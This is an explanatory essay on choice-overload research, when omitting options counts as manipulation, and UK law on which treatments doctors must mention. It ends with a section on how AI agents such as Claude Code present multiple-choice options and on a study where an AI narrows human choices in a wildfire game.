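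Dhar's result suggests that when a self-interested adviser adds poor options to steer a client towards a high-commission fund, those options may also make the client feel better about choosing it.

*Decision task difficulty* depends on circumstances such as how much time someone has to choose, how much information comes with each option and whether she will have to justify her choice. Inbar and colleagues had people choose from 6 or 30 chocolates and made some feel rushed. The larger menu reduced satisfaction and increased regret only among people who felt rushed. Greifeneder and colleagues offered people 6 or 30 pencils and described either one or six features of each pencil. The larger menu reduced satisfaction only when the descriptions covered six features.

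*Preference uncertainty* is how unsure people are of what they want before they see the menu. In an experiment Chernev published in 2003, people chose from 4 or 16 chocolates. Those who had no ideal chocolate in mind held less firmly to their choice after picking from 16. For those who did have an ideal in mind, the larger menu had the opposite effect.

Mogilner and colleagues found something similar with menus of 5 and 50 coffees. The longer menu reduced satisfaction only among people who were relatively unfamiliar with coffee, and it did not do so when the researchers had sorted the options into categories.

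Other research points the opposite way. A 2014 paper by Hadar and Sood, cited in an online reference entry titled *choice overload*, suggests offering more options where people tend to feel ignorant, such as wine, and fewer where they feel knowledgeable, such as soft drinks. Part of the conflict may arise because people can feel ignorant about wine but know what they like. Still, beginners may not always want a short list.

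The *decision goal* is what the person is trying to do. Someone who has to buy a camera today must decide which features to give up, while someone who is only browsing can enjoy the variety. Chernev and colleagues found that overload is more likely when people are mainly trying to save effort.

The evidence for this moderator is the weakest among the four moderators. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, note that nearly all the relevant experiments asked people whether they would rather choose from a small or a large assortment. The answers show which assortment people prefer, but not how they fare when choosing from it.

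Gao and Simonson (2008) ran an experiment with menus of 10 and 50 jelly beans. Some people picked a product and then decided whether to buy it, while others decided whether to buy something and then picked. Gao and Simonson reported overload only among those who picked first. They suggest that people who first decide whether to buy consider how attractive the whole range is, which makes a long menu more appealing.

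The table shows the sizes that Scheibehenne and colleagues calculated for these effects. Positive figures mean people did worse with the larger menu. Their data did not include Dhar's work.

| Experiment | Menus compared | Condition in which overload was more likely | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernev, chocolates | 4 and 16 | No ideal in mind: 0.72 | Ideal in mind: −0.36 |
| Mogilner and colleagues, coffee | 5 and 50 | Less familiar with coffee: 0.64 | More familiar: 0.09 |
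| Greifeneder and colleagues, pencils | 6 and 30 | Six features each: 0.81 | One feature each: −0.12 |
| Inbar and colleagues, chocolates | 6 and 30 | Rushed: 1.21 | Not rushed: 0.08 |
| Gao and Simonson, jelly beans | 10 and 50 | Picked first: 0.22 | Decided whether to buy first: −0.67 |

All of these figures are imprecise because the groups were small. Inbar and colleagues had 21 people in each condition, so the 95 percent confidence interval around their 1.21 runs from about 0.27 to 2.15. Chance could easily have produced Gao and Simonson's 0.22. Their experiment is stronger evidence that having many options appeals to people who have already decided to buy than that it harms anyone else.

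### Why the two meta-analyses seem to disagree

An average effect can be close to zero because there was no effect or because opposite effects cancelled out. Chernev's 2003 paper contributed six results to the analysis by Scheibehenne and colleagues, three for people without a clear ideal (0.72, 0.57 and 0.47) and three for people with one (−0.36, −0.33 and −0.28). Their average is 0.13, which looks negligible, although each of the six is at least 0.28 away from zero.

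Both teams can therefore be right, because they asked different questions. Scheibehenne and colleagues found that longer menus did no harm on average across the experiments they collected, while Chernev and colleagues found that certain conditions make harm more likely. Scheibehenne and colleagues had already found that prior preferences matter, and had described the experiments on time pressure and the number of features as promising.

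Neither average shows how a long menu typically affects a customer. Chernev and colleagues argued in 2010 that many researchers designed their experiments to show that the effect could be reversed. The average of such experiments depends on how many conditions of each kind the researchers chose to run. Adjusting for the moderators doesn't solve this problem, because the adjusted effect still describes a particular mix of conditions, which may not match any real shop.

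The two teams also counted different things. Scheibehenne and colleagues included experiments by Kahn and Wansink that measured how many jelly beans people ate. People ate more when a large assortment was neatly organised, and the team counted this as a benefit of choice, with effects as large as −1.89, although eating more sweets is not obviously a better result. The team also entered an effect of zero for seven experiments that were only vaguely reported as showing no significant difference, which may have pulled the average towards zero.

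### Tests for publication bias

Surprising results may be easier to publish than dull ones. Scheibehenne and colleagues found signs of this: with other factors held constant, published results were 0.27 standard deviations more favourable to choice overload than unpublished ones. More recent experiments also found less overload than earlier ones. Follow-up studies often find weaker effects after a striking early result attracts attention.

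*p-Curve and Effect Size*, by Simonsohn and two colleagues (2014), introduced another method, which estimates an effect using only the *p*-values of published, statistically significant results. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. When there is no effect, significant *p*-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so about a fifth of them fall below 0.01. When there is a real effect, far more of them do. Researchers can therefore estimate the size of the effect from the shape of the distribution, even if none of the nonsignificant results were published.

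Simonsohn and his colleagues applied this method to the experiments on choice overload and reached the opposite conclusion from existing methods. Zhang and Xu list this analysis among those that found a general lack of support for the effect. The result weakens the case for overload as a general rule more than the claim that it occurs under particular conditions, because the method estimates an average across the results included.

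### What the later reanalyses add

Results from the same paper tend to resemble one another because the same people ran the experiments in similar ways. Counting them as independent exaggerates the amount of evidence. McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, reanalysed the data Chernev and colleagues had used, with a model that accounts for this similarity. They found that overload varied substantially with both the moderators and the outcome measured, and that the two may interact.

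Chernev and colleagues had concluded that four outcomes (satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the choice, and switching to another option later) measured overload equally well and were interchangeable. If McShane and Böckenholt are right, a menu could lead many people to put off choosing while leaving those who do choose satisfied, so a claim that a menu "overloads" people is incomplete without a specific outcome.

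Zhang and Xu asked whether the conflicting results could all come from a single pattern, in which people's satisfaction rises to a peak as a menu grows, then falls. Almost all the experiments compare only two menus, so they can't show a peak directly, but Zhang and Xu realised that a peak would affect where the experiments disagree.

Suppose each extra option adds one point of satisfaction up to a peak and subtracts one point after it, and the peak is 10 options for beginners and 14 for experts. In an experiment that compares menus of 2 and 6 options, both groups will be 4 points more satisfied with the larger menu. In one that compares 20 and 24, both will be 4 points less satisfied with the larger menu. But when the menus have 10 and 14 options, beginners lose 4 points with the larger menu and experts gain 4. The results for beginners and experts differ most when the menu sizes are near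 the peaks.

Suppose instead that satisfaction peaks at 12 options for everyone but rises and falls twice as steeply for beginners. Going from 10 options to 14 changes neither group's satisfaction, while going from 2 to 6 raises it by 4 points for experts and 8 for beginners, so the results differ most when the menus are far from the peak. Zhang and Xu proved that, in their model, the results also can't differ most at medium menu sizes if satisfaction only ever rises or only ever falls as the menu grows.

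Zhang and Xu then used the data from Chernev and colleagues, leaving out 3 of the 21 articles because these had only asked people which menu they preferred. They sorted the results by the average size of the two menus compared and measured the scatter among results with similar averages, after correcting for the difference in size between the two menus. The scatter was greatest when the average was 10 to 12 options. They take this as strong evidence that overload exists and that the best menu size varies by situation.

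The argument assumes that experiments with medium-sized menus were otherwise like the rest, which may not be true. Chernev's chocolate experiments compared 4 options with 16, an average of 10, and produced opposite results for people with and without an ideal in mind. If researchers who wanted to show such reversals tended to use menus of about that size, the scatter would be greatest there even without a moving peak. Zhang and Xu found the same pattern when they left out studies one at a time, but that wouldn't rule out this explanation if several studies used similar menus.

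The figure of 10 to 12 is the average size of the two menus in the experiments whose results differed most, not an ideal menu length. In one of the largest experiments (Moser and colleagues, 2017), 611 people chose from a web page showing 12, 24, 40, 50, 60 or 72 chocolates. Average satisfaction was highest with 24 to 50 chocolates, but standard tests found no significant evidence of overload.

### Too few options

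People can also have fewer options than they want, which is called *choice deprivation*. In a 2022 survey of consumers in six countries, Elena Reutskaja and colleagues found that people outside the United States complained more often of too few options than of too many, and that people who felt deprived of choice were less satisfied. The survey can't establish that a lack of options caused the dissatisfaction, but it does suggest that choice overload, the problem the jam experiment drew attention to, is less common than choice deprivation.

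Experiments have shown the benefits of having some choice rather than none. In a 1978 experiment that Misuraca and colleagues describe, half the students picked one of six puzzles to solve, while the researchers assigned a puzzle to the others. The students who picked their own were more motivated and did better.

*Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* (Yeung, Leung and colleagues, December 2025) tested menus of different lengths in digital mental health care, where services often offer many self-care exercises. The researchers randomly assigned 652 people to see 1, 4 or 16 exercises. Everyone could pick one to practise or choose none.

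People who saw several exercises had three to four times the odds of practising one of them, compared with people who saw a single exercise. If half of the people who saw a single exercise practised it, 76 to 79 percent of those who saw several would practise one. People who saw several were also more satisfied with their decision, by 0.24 standard deviations with 4 exercises and 0.36 with 16. Most of the gain therefore came from going from 1 exercise to 4, and there was no sign that 16 was too many.

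In Yeung and colleagues' experiment, people with more anxiety symptoms or stronger negative emotions were more satisfied with the exercise they chose from the longest menu, which had 16, and felt that it had helped them more. Yeung and colleagues had expected anxious people to do worse with that menu, because earlier studies had found that they had more difficulty deciding, and were more likely to put off a choice, when they had many options. Yeung and colleagues suggest that people in distress have a stronger need for something that works, and that a longer menu is more likely to contain it. They call this evidence tentative. They recruited participants through university emails and social media, so patients in treatment might respond differently.

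The experiment is still useful because it concerns a more important choice than which jam to buy. It also shows that predicting overload from a plausible story about mental effort is risky. Anxious people may well find a long menu harder to use than a short one and still benefit more from it.

### What can be predicted about a given menu

The number of options alone doesn't predict overload well. Researchers have found harm from 16 options and none from 72. Knowing the conditions makes it easier to guess whether more options will help or harm, but not by how much.

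Suppose the adviser from the first section hands the client a list of 30 funds, describes each with six figures and asks for a decision by noon. The client has never invested before, the funds are all respectable, and none is clearly the best. Each of these conditions has made overload more likely in at least one experiment. The adviser should expect her to put off the decision, or to choose a fund and doubt the choice later.

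An experienced investor would probably have no trouble with the same 30 funds. If she already knew she wanted a cheap fund that tracks the world's stock markets, a longer list would make her more likely to find one. The adviser could also help the inexperienced client without removing any funds, by giving her a week to choose, sorting the funds into a few categories and describing each fund with fewer figures.

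The effect of showing options as pictures may depend on the size of the menu. Misuraca and colleagues cite experiments by Townsend and Kahn (2014) in which pictures made people more likely to choose from a small menu. With a large menu, pictures made the choice seem more complex, and people were more likely to put it off.

Personality seems to be less useful for predicting overload. Scheibehenne and colleagues list four studies that tested whether overload is greater among "maximizers", people who look for the best option instead of one that is good enough, and none confirmed it.

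The research barely applies to a menu as short as the adviser's, which had three options, or four with mortgage repayment. In the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues combined, the small menus had seven options on average, so even the group that was supposed to be free of overload usually chose from more than four. Mortgage repayment was also clearly better for the client than the certificate, and an option that stands out in this way tends to make a choice easier.

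The outcomes researchers measured also limit what they can predict. They mostly asked whether people chose something, how satisfied they were and whether they regretted it. They rarely checked whether people ended up with the option they would have ranked highest if they had considered everything. This hardly matters with jam, because taste is personal and a bad choice costs a few dollars. But the client who took the certificate would probably have said she was satisfied and had no regrets, because she didn't know what she had missed. A menu can therefore do well on all the usual measures even if it leaves out the best option.

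## When leaving options out is justified and when it is manipulation

Menu-makers often say that they leave options out for the chooser's own good. That defence depends on four premises:

1. A long menu would harm this chooser.
2. Cutting options prevents the harm better than sorting them, grouping them or showing them in stages.
3. The chooser would have rejected the options that the menu-maker cuts.
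4. The chooser can find out that options are missing and get them back.

If the first two premises are true, cutting options does some good. If the other two are also true, the chooser's loss is limited. A menu-maker who cuts options for another reason, such as a lack of shelf space, needs a different defence.

### Testing the four premises

The first premise is about a particular chooser, so research on choice overload supports it only under the right conditions, such as when a hurried beginner faces options that are hard to compare. The premise also conflicts with the standard economic assumption that an extra option can't leave anyone worse off. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin rejected that assumption, according to *Dworkin on Choice*, a page of teaching notes from Pomona College. In his 1982 essay *Is more choice better than less?*, Dworkin pointed out that choosing takes time and effort,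 and that people become responsible for what they could have chosen. For example, once a test for a genetic condition exists, relatives may blame parents who decline it.

Dworkin's argument shows that an extra option can do harm, but not that leaving it off a menu prevents the harm. A doctor who doesn't mention the test spares the parents a hard decision. But relatives who know about the test may still blame the parents.

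The second premise often fails because gentler remedies exist. In the coffee experiment by Mogilner and colleagues, sorting 50 coffees into categories was enough to prevent the loss of satisfaction. An adviser with 30 funds to offer can put four on the first page and the rest on the second. To justify cutting the other 26, the adviser would have to show that the second page itself does harm. It can, for example when a recovering gambler has asked never to hear about speculative trades, or when an ambulance crew has no time to read a second page.

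To satisfy the third premise, the menu-maker must know what the chooser would reject, and a self-interested adviser needs the same knowledge to steer her. Some options are worse to leave out by mistake than others. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a one in ten chance that a client would rather repay her mortgage than buy a certificate of deposit, in which case repaying it would gain her $1,500. Leaving repayment out then costs her $150 on average, which far outweighs the trouble of reading one more line. Leaving out the thirtieth fund on a list matters less, because even if she would have preferred it, she would probably gain only a few dollars.

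Joseph Raz's work on autonomy suggests another way to judge which options a menu-maker may leave out. He argued in 1986 that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, and that variety matters more than number. A choice among a hundred identical houses is worth less than a choice between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. By this standard, a menu of an index fund, a bond fund, a certificate and mortgage repayment is better than a menu of thirty certificates.

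*Do we have too much choice* counts Raz among several theorists who seem to hold what it calls the Sufficiency View, that expanding people's freedom of choice is important only up to about the level well-off citizens of rich liberal countries have now. The view concerns how much choice a society should provide, so it can't determine which options an adviser should list. Someone with plenty of options in life can still lose $1,500 because an adviser didn't mention one.

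Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, describes it as a standard liberal claim that freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, as well as for what it helps people get. If so, a person may lose something when an option is taken away, even one she would have rejected. If the option is only left unmentioned, she can still take it if she thinks of it.

The fourth premise protects the chooser when the menu-maker is wrong about the third. It is technically easy to satisfy, because almost any adviser would answer a direct question. But people rarely ask what is missing, and inviting them to name "something else" does little to help them think of it. A menu-maker who relies on this premise should say that there are more options, where to find them and why they are not on the main list. For example, they could write, "The other 26 funds cost more than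 these four, and they are on page two."

### A retirement plan that removed nearly half its funds

*Simplifying choices in defined contribution retirement plan design* (Keim and Mitchell, 2017) studied a large American firm that deleted nearly half of the funds in its retirement plan. It used administrative records to compare how "streamlined" employees, who had held deleted funds, and other employees divided their savings afterwards.

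The streamlined employees moved into funds that charged lower fees and traded less often, which also reduces costs. Keim and Mitchell estimated that these roughly 2,100 employees could save $20.2 million in total over 20 years, or more than $9,400 each (about $470 a year). The employees also held less of their savings in shares, and their portfolios were less exposed to most market-wide risks.

These results provide little evidence about the first premise, because the savings came from cheaper funds and not from an easier choice. If the firm had replaced every expensive fund with a cheap one and kept the menu just as long, its employees might have saved as much. The study is better evidence that the type of funds on a menu matters than that the number does.

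The firm has a stronger case on the second premise. Keim and Mitchell did not compare deletion with a gentler change, such as listing the cheapest funds first. But savers tend to leave their money where it is. In the retirement plans that Pool and colleagues studied, most of the money that left poor funds left because the plan changed its menu. Reordering the list would therefore probably have moved much less money than deleting funds did.

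The third premise seems to fail, since the affected employees had chosen the funds that the firm removed. The firm could reply that they would have rejected those funds if they had understood the fees. That is plausible when a cheaper fund holds nearly the same investments, but less so when the removed fund served a purpose that no other fund on the menu did.

The move out of shares is harder to judge. Suppose an employee has $100,000 in the plan, and shares return an average of 4 percentage points a year more than bonds. If the change led her to move $12,000 from shares to bonds, she would expect to earn $480 less a year, which would cancel out the average saving, but she would also take less risk. Whether she is better off depends on her age and on how much risk she wants, which the firm may not have known.

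As for the fourth premise, employees who held a deleted fund would almost certainly have noticed its removal, but someone who joined the firm a year later would see only the shorter menu. Some American plans let savers buy outside funds through a brokerage account, so anyone determined enough to look for the missing options can still buy them.

The figures come from one firm, and the savings are projected over 20 years. The employees who held the deleted funds may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. The TIAA Institute, which belongs to a large provider of retirement plans, helped fund the research. Even so, the savings are large enough to suggest that removing poor funds can help people who would never have moved their money themselves. The best defence of the firm is that the funds it removed were poor value. An employer can check that far more easily than it can find out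 whether its staff feel overwhelmed.

### Changing options and changing information

An omission can fail all four premises without being manipulation, since the menu-maker may have made an honest mistake. What else manipulation requires depends partly on what the menu-maker changed. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King distinguished manipulating a person's options from manipulating her information about them. An omission usually changes the information, although it looks like a change to the options. The adviser's silence affected only what the client knew or had in mind, whereas a ban on early repayment would have changed her options.

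Some writers would call only one of these manipulation. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Claudia Mills reserves the word for influence on a person's beliefs and desires. Raz similarly says that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with people's options but perverts the way they reach decisions. By these definitions the adviser's silence could be manipulation and the ban on repayment could not, even though the client can undo the silence by asking a question but can't undo the ban. The political scientist William Riker was more interested in cases like the ban, which include gerrymandering and which he called "structuring the world so you can win".

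When a committee's chair leaves a site off the ballot, members may forget it, and they can't vote for it even if they remember it.

### Accounts of manipulation

Philosophers who try to define manipulation mostly discuss guilt trips, flattery, nagging and lies. Leaving out an option without lying is a useful test of their definitions, because the victim may reason well from the options she has seen.

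If manipulation has to bypass reason altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then the adviser did not manipulate the client, who carefully compared three products. Under Cass Sunstein's looser definition, an influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection. The adviser's sheet gave the client plenty to reflect on but left out the most important option, and it is unclear whether that engaged the client's reflection enough to avoid being manipulative.

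Massimo Renzo's account fits the case better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo thinks manipulators exploit people's ability to reason to stop them from responding properly to the reasons they have. An adviser who surrounds one product with two worse ones to earn a commission relies on the client to compare them correctly. Reasoning well makes her more likely to pick the product the adviser wants to sell.

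Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. This clearly covers an adviser who changes the subject whenever debts come up. It less clearly covers an adviser who stays silent but would answer if asked, because the client could easily ask but is unlikely to.

Klenk objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that some manipulation, such as a parent's guilt trip, is obvious to its victim. He also argues that the hidden-influence definition makes manipulation depend too much on how the victim reacts. If an adviser gives two clients the same sheet for the same selfish reason, and only the first remembers her mortgage, then by this definition the adviser manipulated only the second. The definition's defenders could reply that the adviser tried to manipulate both. But Klenk thinks the definition encourages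 governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators, because it excuses the adviser whenever a client sees through the trick.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false. Attention falls short if a person focuses too much on something less relevant, so someone could manipulate a client with three glossy brochures even if the client never forms a false belief about repayment. In 2025 Noggle developed a broader account, in which manipulation works by inducing mistakes.

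Writers in this tradition disagree about whose standards count. Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulation depends on what the manipulator thinks. On this view, an adviser who never mentions repaying a cheap mortgage, because they sincerely believe it is foolish, is not trying to lead anyone astray. Other writers, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the influence actually makes the person's thinking worse, in which case the adviser's sincerity would not settle whether the omission was manipulative.

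Klenk proposes defining manipulation by two conditions. The manipulator uses some method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether the method reveals to that person any reasons they have for doing, thinking or feeling it. Klenk first called this carelessness, but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he now calls it indifference, because people took "careless" to mean lazy, and manipulators can be very thorough.

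An adviser who shows clients a three-product sheet only because it sells is manipulative by this definition, even if every line is true and the clients never suspect anything. Klenk also counts as manipulative those paternalists who care whether people have good reasons to act but not whether the method reveals those reasons. An employer that quietly removed expensive funds might therefore have manipulated its staff for their own good. Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition and suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents influence young children.

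Read literally, the definition is incomplete because it covers only reasons *for* the option that the manipulator is promoting. An adviser could take great care to explain every real advantage of the certificate and leave out only a better option. To cover this case, the second condition would also have to include reasons against buying the certificate.

Sunstein also defends "choice engines", which depend on short menus. These tools, some of them powered by AI, recommend products to suit a particular shopper. He argues that they can help people who lack information or make predictable errors, such as ignoring fuel costs when buying a car, while leaving them free to choose something else. But he warns that self-interested companies could use them to exploit the same errors.

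This defence relies on the third and fourth premises, since the engine must correctly identify what the shopper would reject and the shopper must be able to override it. The engine also avoids manipulation, as Sunstein defines it, if it explains its choices. If it shows three cars and lists running costs as the reason for dropping the others, the shopper can consider that reason and dispute it. If it shows them without explanation, she can't tell whether it dropped the others to benefit her or the dealer.

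### Hard cases

The table applies four of these accounts to an adviser who stays silent to earn a commission and to three harder cases.

| Account | Adviser who wants the commission | Shop that stocks only its own brand | Friend who leaves out a restaurant they dislike | Adviser who never thought of the mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason altogether | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
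| Hidden influence | Manipulation, if the client couldn't easily notice | Not manipulation, if customers know what kind of shop it is | Unclear, since it is easy to look up restaurants | Unclear, since the adviser hid nothing on purpose |
| Trickery, by the manipulator's own standards | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, if the friend thinks the restaurant is bad | Not manipulation |
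| Indifference to the chooser's reasons | Manipulation | Manipulation, read literally | Depends on why the friend left it out | Manipulation only if the adviser didn't care |

The adviser who wants the commission might argue that every sheet leaves something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. He is still to blame for this, even though some bumping was inevitable.

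Klenk's definition seems too broad because it counts the shop as manipulative. The shop chooses its stock to sell its own coffee, without considering whether the selection reveals anyone's reasons for buying. Yet customers don't expect a brand's own shop to stock its rivals, and they can usually buy other coffee nearby. Klenk could accept that the shop is manipulative and deny that it does anything wrong, but would then need something other than indifference to explain why the adviser's silence is worse.

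Patricia Greenspan thinks manipulation is immoral when it violates the terms of a relationship. Sophie Gibert thinks it is wrong only when it infringes some other right. A client who has asked for general advice about her money is entitled to hear about good uses for it, regardless of who profits from them. A coffee brand has no similar duty to tell a shopper about her other options. But if an assistant offers to find her "the best machine for your kitchen", she is entitled to hear about them, because the assistant is then acting as an adviser.

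Suppose a friend suggests three restaurants for your anniversary but leaves out a Korean one because they can't stand the food. The third premise fails because the friend left out what they would reject rather than what you would. If they assumed everyone dislikes the place, they made an honest mistake. If they know you love it and are coming along, they have a fair reason to object. But by not mentioning it, they take away your chance to argue. In either case, they could have said, "There's also the Korean place, but I can't stand it." Still, little is at stake, and you can find other restaurants on your phone.

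If manipulation requires an intention to mislead, the adviser who never thought of the mortgage did not manipulate the client. But Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. An adviser who wants a sale and never asks clients about their debts could meet that standard, while one who asks, and whose client forgets to mention the mortgage, would not.

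People may also overlook an option because forgetting it suits them. Kate Manne describes a woman named Joan who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan makes them feel guilty, and arguably manipulates them, without consciously intending to. Similarly, an adviser who earns nothing when clients repay their mortgages may gradually stop thinking of that option. If the adviser would have remembered it had it paid a commission, the oversight was not entirely innocent, even if the adviser honestly believes it was.

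### What British doctors have to mention

Courts can ask what a competent professional would have told the client, without having to decide whether the client was manipulated. In the United Kingdom, judges have settled in some detail which treatments a doctor has to mention.

Under the *professional practice test*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did as proper. Lawyers often call this the Bolam test, after a 1957 case. Tan (2024) explains in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* that the Supreme Court departed from an earlier House of Lords decision in 2015, ruling in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* that the test no longer applied to a doctor's duty to give advice.

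Mrs Montgomery was diabetic and small, and was expecting a larger than usual baby. Diabetic women have a 9 to 10 percent risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth. She had raised concerns, but her doctor did not tell her about this risk, believing that she would then ask for a caesarean section and that caesareans were not in mothers' interests. Her son's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

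The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of any treatment they recommend, and of "any reasonable alternative or variant treatments". A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. It no longer matters whether other doctors would have withheld the information.

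The doctor withheld a fact to keep her patient from choosing a particular option, although she did not lie and meant well. The third premise was false, because the court found that Mrs Montgomery would probably have chosen the caesarean.

*Montgomery* left open who decides which alternatives are "reasonable". That question came up after the death of Neil McCulloch, who had gone into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist did not mention anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. He was not in pain when she saw him, and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart that these drugs can treat. He had a cardiac arrest and died the day after leaving hospital for the second time. His family argued that the doctor should have told him about the drugs.

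In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court ruled against a patient's family and held that the professional practice test determines which treatments are reasonable alternatives. The judges gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, each supported by a responsible body of medical opinion. The doctor considers only four of them reasonable, and a responsible body of opinion supports that view too. The doctor must then tell the patient about those four, including their advantages, disadvantages and material risks, and about having no treatment if that is reasonable. The doctor is not negligent for leaving out the other six.

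The UK Supreme Court also set limits on what doctors may leave out. If a doctor judges four of ten possible treatments reasonable, they can't mention only the one they prefer or drop one because the patient seems uninterested, though the patient may ask to hear more or less. The doctor need not mention any of the other six, even one that they know other responsible doctors consider reasonable.

### The court's reasons and its critics

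The judges argued that identifying reasonable treatments takes medical skill, just as identifying the risks of an operation does. The British Medical Association and the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, had both stressed the role of clinical judgement.

The UK Supreme Court also wanted to avoid a conflict in the doctor's role. It quoted a Scottish judge, Lord Boyd, who had imagined a patient whose other illness made the usual treatment dangerous. If patients decided what counts as reasonable, he argued, the doctor might have to tell that patient about a treatment that no doctor should give them. The judges added that "bombarding" patients with every possible treatment could make their decisions worse. They also feared that doctors who couldn't predict what a court would later call reasonable might protect themselves by listing everything.

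The family's lawyers had argued that a doctor's view of which treatments are suitable includes a value judgement that the patient may disagree with. They said that if doctors control the list, the options a patient hears about will depend on which doctor they see. The lawyers accepted medical expertise as the test of which treatments a doctor should know about, but wanted a court to decide which ones the doctor should have mentioned. The judges called this argument "beguiling but flawed", because distinguishing possible treatments from reasonable ones also takes medical judgement.

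Critics made similar points after the ruling. The law firm CMS, in *(Un)Reasonable alternative treatment*, wrote that the court "rows back" on *Montgomery*. Sarela (2024), in *The Supreme Court's decision in McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*, asks whether the judgment condones injustice in healthcare. The court's own example of ten treatments shows why someone might think it does. One doctor could consider treatments 1 to 4 reasonable, and another treatments 5 to 8. If responsible opinion supports both, two patients with the same illness could lawfully hear about entirely different treatments. In the worst case, a patient would hear only about the four treatments she would like least, and would end up with her seventh choice.

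A doctor who chose the four options to steer the patient would not be exercising clinical judgement, so the ruling should not protect that doctor. A court can also reject expert support for the doctor's choice if it finds that support unreasonable or illogical. But these safeguards help only patients who learn which options were left out, and they usually learn this after something has gone wrong.

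The judges' concern about bombarding patients corresponds to the first premise, and it is more plausible for frightened patients than for people buying jam. But the judges offered no evidence that six more treatments would overwhelm a patient, and they said little about the second premise. A doctor could describe four treatments in full and add, "There are others that I don't think suit you, though some doctors would offer two of them. Ask me if you'd like to know more." This would take a few seconds and tell the patient that a second opinion might be worthwhile. Lord Boyd's patient might even be safer knowing about the usual treatment and why it would be dangerous, since another doctor who didn't know about the first illness might prescribe it.

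The judges considered a similar duty, limited to treatments the doctor knows other responsible doctors support. They rejected it because they thought it was too complicated and would cause the same conflict. Their ruling covers only what doctors must say to avoid liability, so doctors may still mention the other treatments.

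## AI systems that offer people options

AI systems now draw up short lists of options for people to choose from, as advisers do. One product with public rules is Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and edits software at a user's request. When there are several ways to do a task, its language model, Claude, can pause and ask the user multiple-choice questions. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build applications on the agent, Claude writes both the questions and the options, and can ask one to four questions at a time, with two to four options each. The developer's application only displays them and sends back the user's answers.

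Suppose a shop owner asks for a program to keep track of orders. Claude asks which database to use, where to run the program, who should be able to log in and what the main screen should look like. Each question has four options, and all 256 combinations of answers lead to a new program, so the owner has less control than the number of choices suggests. The questions leave out the option of using the software in the shop's till, which may already be able to track orders.

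The documentation says the options "won't always cover what users want" and advises developers to add an "Other" choice that accepts typed text. Whether users can write in their own answer therefore depends partly on the developer. The company LangChain builds this choice into its own agent's tool, and its instructions to the model, *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, state that "Other" is always available. Google's programming agent, Gemini CLI, also asks up to four questions at a time. According to Google's *Ask User Tool*, multiple choice is the default, but the model can also ask a yes-or-no question or let users answer in their own words.

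An "Other" box probably recovers only some of the missing answers, as it did in the survey experiments. Programmers may supply more of them than survey respondents did, because they know their own projects. Research on choice overload gives little support for a limit as low as four options, because it mostly compared longer menus.

Claude Code also asks for permission before some actions, such as deleting files. A user who can only approve or refuse is in the same position as the Oregon voters deciding on a school budget. But the documentation shows developers how to let users change a command before it runs, or refuse it and suggest something else.

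### An AI that narrows the choice

Users of a programming agent can ignore its list, but Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people have to choose from the AI's list, in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. They had 1,600 people each play ten rounds of a wildfire game set in a forest of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire spreads at random to neighbouring tiles, more easily where the trees are dense. Players try to save as many tiles as possible, and the researchers doubled the pay of the top tenth.

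An AI trained on 150,000 simulated games scores each burning tile by how useful it would be to put it out. The system rescales the scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then lets the player choose only among tiles within a margin *ε* (epsilon) of the best. Suppose five burning tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.88, 0.6 and 0. If *ε* is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.9 and the player chooses between the first two. If *ε* is 1, the player can choose any of the five, and if *ε* is 0, the player can choose only the first.

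The system also adds a small random amount to every score except the best. In the study, this would have lifted the 0.88 tile over the cut-off about one time in 20. The randomness makes the players' average results change gradually as *ε* changes, so the result for one value of *ε* helps to estimate the results for nearby values.

This makes it easier to find the best *ε*. The researchers' algorithm splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and has people play some games at the midpoint of each half. It drops any part of the range that does much worse than the best, splits what remains and repeats. In a test on the study's data, the algorithm came closer to the best *ε* than spreading the same number of games evenly over the range.

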